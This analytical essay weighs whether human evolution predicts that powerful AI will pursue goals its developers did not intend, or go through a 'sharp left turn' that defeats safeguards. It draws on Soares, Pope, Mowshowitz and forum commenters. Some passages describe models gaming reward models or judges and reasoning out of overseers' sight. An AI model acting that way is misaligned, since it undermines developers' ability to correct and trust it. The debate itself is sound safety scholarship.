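Yudkowsky and Soares need to show more than a possibility, because they predict that a powerful AI's goals would have little to do with what its developers wanted. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the prediction using the example of food. Our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, but now that people have invented fast food and biscuits, the same liking leads many people to eat badly. What people pursued had always differed slightly from what was good for them, and new technology made that difference large. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way.

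Gradient descent can produce the same pattern, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on evolution. Suppose a network estimates the value of a food as *a* × sweetness + *b* × vitamins. Its training examples are fruit, which has 5 units of each and a value of 5, and leaves, which have 1 unit of each and a value of 1. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit both foods exactly. If both start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally until each is ½. The network then gives a new soft drink with 10 units of sweetness and no vitamins a value of 5, the same as fruit, although its true value is 0.

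The developers can repair this by adding the drink to the examples, since only *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fit all three, but they have to think of the drink first. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligent AI would invent things its developers hadn't thought of, and that one serious mistake might be too many. This is a better argument than the bare comparison with evolution because it includes the features that evolution and training have to share: several goals fit the training equally well, the system later gets options that separate those goals, and nobody corrects it in time.

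Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human history is not an example of this pattern. Each person starts learning afresh in the environment they are born into, so people today and people 50,000 years ago are the products of separate training runs, rather than one trained system moved to a new environment. In the food example, the soft drink is already in a modern child's training data, and the child usually learns to want it by drinking it. This happens because evolution left the child a brain that treats sweetness as a reward, and selection can't revise that reward within one childhood.

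Pope uses the term *bi-level optimisation* for how evolution shaped human values. Evolution changed the learning process and the brain's reward circuits, and those, together with each person's experiences, produced that person's values. Pope argues that developers have no such intermediary, because gradient descent adjusts the model itself.

Other critics add that each life gives selection very little information, since selection depends only on how many descendants a person leaves, whereas developers can score every answer and choose the examples. Our ancestors also had no idea of genetic fitness, so there were no inherited differences in how much they valued it for selection to act on. A language model can explain what its developers want, but it can understand an aim without adopting it, as it does when it plays a villain convincingly.

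Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He isn't comforted that people's values depend on how they learn and what they learn from, because it suggests that an AI's values will also depend on the details of its training, and developers keep training more capable systems with new data and methods. Pope replied that he was baffled, because an AI's values could hardly come from anywhere else, and developers control those details. Both points are sound. Developers can use that control to make a good outcome more likely, but only if they know which details matter.

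Defenders of a looser analogy make a stronger reply to Pope about the missing intermediary. Developers often collect people's ratings of answers, train a second network to imitate the ratings, and use that network to reward the model being trained. This *reward model* works somewhat like the brain's inherited reward circuits, so it restores some of the two-level structure. A model can learn to score well with the reward model in ways that the people who gave the ratings would dislike. But developers can inspect the result and retrain the reward model within the same week, whereas selection needs many generations to change a reward circuit.

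Selective breeding suggests that control of this kind can work fairly well. Dogs have lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Some people who find this reassuring also point out that a vastly more intelligent dog might still want a better owner than any human. Breeding is also cruder than gradient descent, because breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

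People also disagree about how far human goals diverged from evolution's. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so anyone who uses the argument has to choose something to treat as its goal. If the chosen goal is for individuals to want to spread their genes as widely as possible, humans have diverged from it almost completely. If it is a large human population, they seem to have diverged much less, because the population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion now. That growth may not last, since birth rates have fallen below the replacement level in many countries.

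Human evolution gives developers a reason to look for goals that fit the training and fail later, but it is a poor guide to how far those goals will diverge from the intended ones. That depends on how much feedback the system gets, whether it can represent the intended goal, and how quickly someone corrects mistakes, and evolution and AI training differ on all three. A finding about evolution would carry over to AI only if these differences were irrelevant or somebody measured and allowed for them, as when medical results are applied to a new population. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that researchers can now directly observe how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training. That evidence may be poor, but it comes from AI systems rather than from evolution.

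### Whether the loose analogy predicts anything else

If evolution resembles AI training, it should help predict ordinary facts about neural networks, not only disasters. One contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some facts that fit the analogy. A network can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, as a species can adapt to one habitat and fail outside it. Networks often forget an old task when developers train them on a new one, and species lose organs they no longer need. Training a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs tends to make it worse overall, and bacteria that resist an antibiotic usually lose out to ordinary bacteria when the antibiotic is absent.

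The writer 1a3orn replies that it is easy to find such parallels afterwards, and that the brain is the better source of predictions. Engineers borrowed from the brain when they designed convolutional networks, which process images, and *experience replay*, in which a program relearns from stored past events. 1a3orn knows of no comparable case in which evolution inspired an advance. Evolution and network training also favour different solutions. A mutation can spread even if the resulting brain needs ten million steps in a row to do something, as long as those steps use little energy, while the networks in common use have to compute their answers in relatively few steps.

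They also discuss a possible test, the step size in gradient descent, which engineers usually reduce as training goes on. 1a3orn doubts that evolution has a counterpart, but another contributor points out that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so someone clever could have predicted the practice. The discussion gives no example of anyone doing so, and the prediction also depends on assuming that a network becomes more complex during training.

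The parallels are real, but most of them would hold for almost any process that improves something by small steps. They support the coarse match between selection and gradient descent. Someone who accepts all of them can still hold any view on how far an AI's goals will diverge. A third contributor thinks that evolution and the brain are both useful analogies and that two are better than one. This seems right when the analogies are used to suggest questions, and many people defend the argument about goals in the same way. They say that thinking about evolution helps us notice something in AI training, and that we should then set evolution aside and study the training.

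### The jump in human abilities

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Soares argued in 2022 that AI systems may go through a similar *sharp left turn*, a sudden rise in ability across many areas at once, during which the methods that had kept the AI's behaviour acceptable stop working. Roughly, he argued that evolution slowly produced a faster process, the human mind, whose gains then far exceeded anything selection had built in. Gradient descent might likewise produce something inside a network that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve it. According to Pope, Soares uses the human case as evidence that this tends to happen when one process of improvement produces another.

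Pope explains the human jump by culture. Most animals' learning dies with them, but once human beings could teach their children, some of what each generation learned survived. He estimates the difference this made:

1. Suppose a brain makes two learning steps per second. Over a generation of 20 years, that is about 1.26 billion steps.
2. Natural selection makes one step per generation.
3. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into the culture. That is still about 126,000 steps per generation.

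Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. His calculation assumes that a step in one brain is worth as much as a step of selection, which nobody knows how to measure. He thinks the step in the brain is probably worth more. Even if it were worth a thousandth as much, culture would still be over a hundred times faster, so the explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures.

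On this account, the jump came from removing a bottleneck. The brain's learning had been powerful for a long time, but its results kept disappearing. Pope argues that AI training lacks this bottleneck because gradient descent keeps what earlier steps achieved. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but they give it much more computation than the last. If each model got ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the earlier computation would add only about 11 per cent (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 and so on).

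To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, developers would have to do three things:

- build a learning process whose own measure of success doesn't mention human aims;
- give it about a billion times more computation than the process that supervises it;
- let it run without supervision.

He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about ability. Researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process improves an inner learner. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and researchers later got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner process.

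Pope illustrates his view with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't use landmines, so they have nothing to learn from this. Mowshowitz replies that if such a company had built the world's best cars and dominated the market, that would be a good reason to worry about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

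### How much the jump is evidence of

The joke reflects a disagreement about evidence, which Pope sets out in terms of probabilities. The question is how likely the human jump was if processes like evolution and training generally tend to produce jumps, and how likely it was if they don't. Suppose someone starts out thinking such a tendency is as likely as not.

| Chance of the human jump with a general tendency | Chance without one | Resulting belief in the tendency |
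|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Pope attributes something like the first row to Soares. Pope himself holds the view in the last row, because he thinks the bottleneck and its removal made a jump almost certain even without any general tendency. Mowshowitz agrees that the jump would be no evidence if it were that certain, but he doesn't think it was. He imagines a world in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He would expect a smoother future for AI in that world, so he thinks the actual history is some evidence. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible.

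Pope explains well why progress sped up once people could teach one another, but not why apes' brains came to support that kind of teaching, which Mowshowitz also wants to know. Pope thinks ancestral brains improved smoothly. If he is right, a small improvement in brains led to a very large change in abilities once it made culture possible. That is compatible with a bottleneck peculiar to animals, but it would also show that smooth improvement in a system can have sudden results.

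Mowshowitz also objects to the three conditions. He doesn't see why it matters whether developers build the inner process deliberately, or why it needs a billion times more computation rather than just enough to outperform its supervisor. Pope replies that he was listing what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, not everything that could go wrong. They are partly describing the jump at different levels of detail. Pope takes "the same thing happening again" to mean the same causes, while Mowshowitz takes it to mean a very rapid rise in ability that defeats existing safeguards, whatever causes it.

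Pope accepts that AI could improve very fast, either by helping with AI research or by looking for its own new training data. He expects a smaller jump from either route than culture gave humans, because neither would suddenly release a process many thousands of times faster than the one before. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to train other people and prepare what their children learn from. He asks why many copies of an AI doing research at computer speed wouldn't accelerate it enormously. He would count a change over a few years as sharp, since the industrial age lasted centuries and the farming age millennia.

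Pope recommends drawing a causal model of each process rather than comparing degrees of resemblance. We can then use the human case to learn about the variables the models share and work out what follows for AI. Both models contain the rule that more steps of a stronger learning process produce more progress. In the human model, culture suddenly multiplied the useful steps, so the rule predicts a jump in progress. In the AI model, the steps increase with computing power, so the same rule predicts that the present trend will continue. Pearl and Bareinboim recommend the same procedure in their theory of transport, and it shows why two systems that share a mechanism can have different outcomes. The procedure depends on having the right variables in the AI model.

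### Whether AI has a bottleneck of its own

The most direct challenge to Pope comes from a commenter on Mowshowitz's reply, who accepts Pope's account of human history but denies that AI has already escaped the bottleneck. The commenter argues that a person who has proved a theorem can explain it to a colleague, who can then use it without repeating the proof, whereas a language model that proves a theorem loses it when the conversation ends. Training the model on the proof makes it better at retracing the steps, but the model can't use the theorem freely unless it is also trained on many examples of the theorem in use.

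The commenter cites the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned from its training texts that A is B may be unable to say what B is. For instance, a model that has learned only that a certain composer wrote a certain opera may fail when asked who wrote the opera. Another commenter replies that people have this trouble too, since anyone who learns vocabulary from flashcards has to practise in both directions.

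If the first commenter is right, models in use resemble animals without culture. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each work out a useful trick today. Tomorrow's copies will start without those tricks unless developers save them, either in notes that later copies read or by adding the results to the next model's training data. A much better way of saving them could speed up progress through the mechanism Pope describes, but the size of the effect depends on how much learning is currently lost. On Pope's figures, humans lost about a billion steps of learning for every step of selection. If developers used ten times as much computation to run models as to train them, the corresponding ratio would be about ten to one, which is large but not comparable to the human figure.

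Pope thinks there is a further limit on what models can teach themselves. He describes a loop in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and developers train the model on those, then repeat the process. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. This works as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. In chess it always can, because the rules determine who won, and mathematical proofs are also easy to check. Most scientific theories and military strategies are much harder to judge, so after a while the model learns to satisfy the judge instead of improving. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but worries that the model would inherit any flaws in the judge and that each round would make them worse.

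Newer training methods bring AI a little closer to Pope's three conditions than it was in 2023. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so a model may take many steps for each change to its parameters. Some people have asked whether this makes evolution a better analogy after all, but two important differences remain. Developers can reward or penalise the reasoning itself as well as the answer, while natural selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. A model also begins each problem with everything it learned in earlier training, including about human values, whereas a newborn starts with only what its genes provide. The first difference would disappear if models came to reason in a form that people can't read.

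Whether safeguards would survive a jump is a separate question from whether one will happen, and Pope proposes a way to test it that doesn't involve evolution. He lists eight methods for making models behave as developers intend and eleven recent advances in ability, and expects hardly any of the advances to break any of the methods. Researchers could pick one from each list at random and measure whether the advance makes the method less effective. Mowshowitz accepts that good results so far are some evidence, but his prediction is about systems far more capable than any that researchers could test. Applying the finding to those systems requires assuming that nothing relevant changes between today's models and them, and he and Pope disagree about that assumption.
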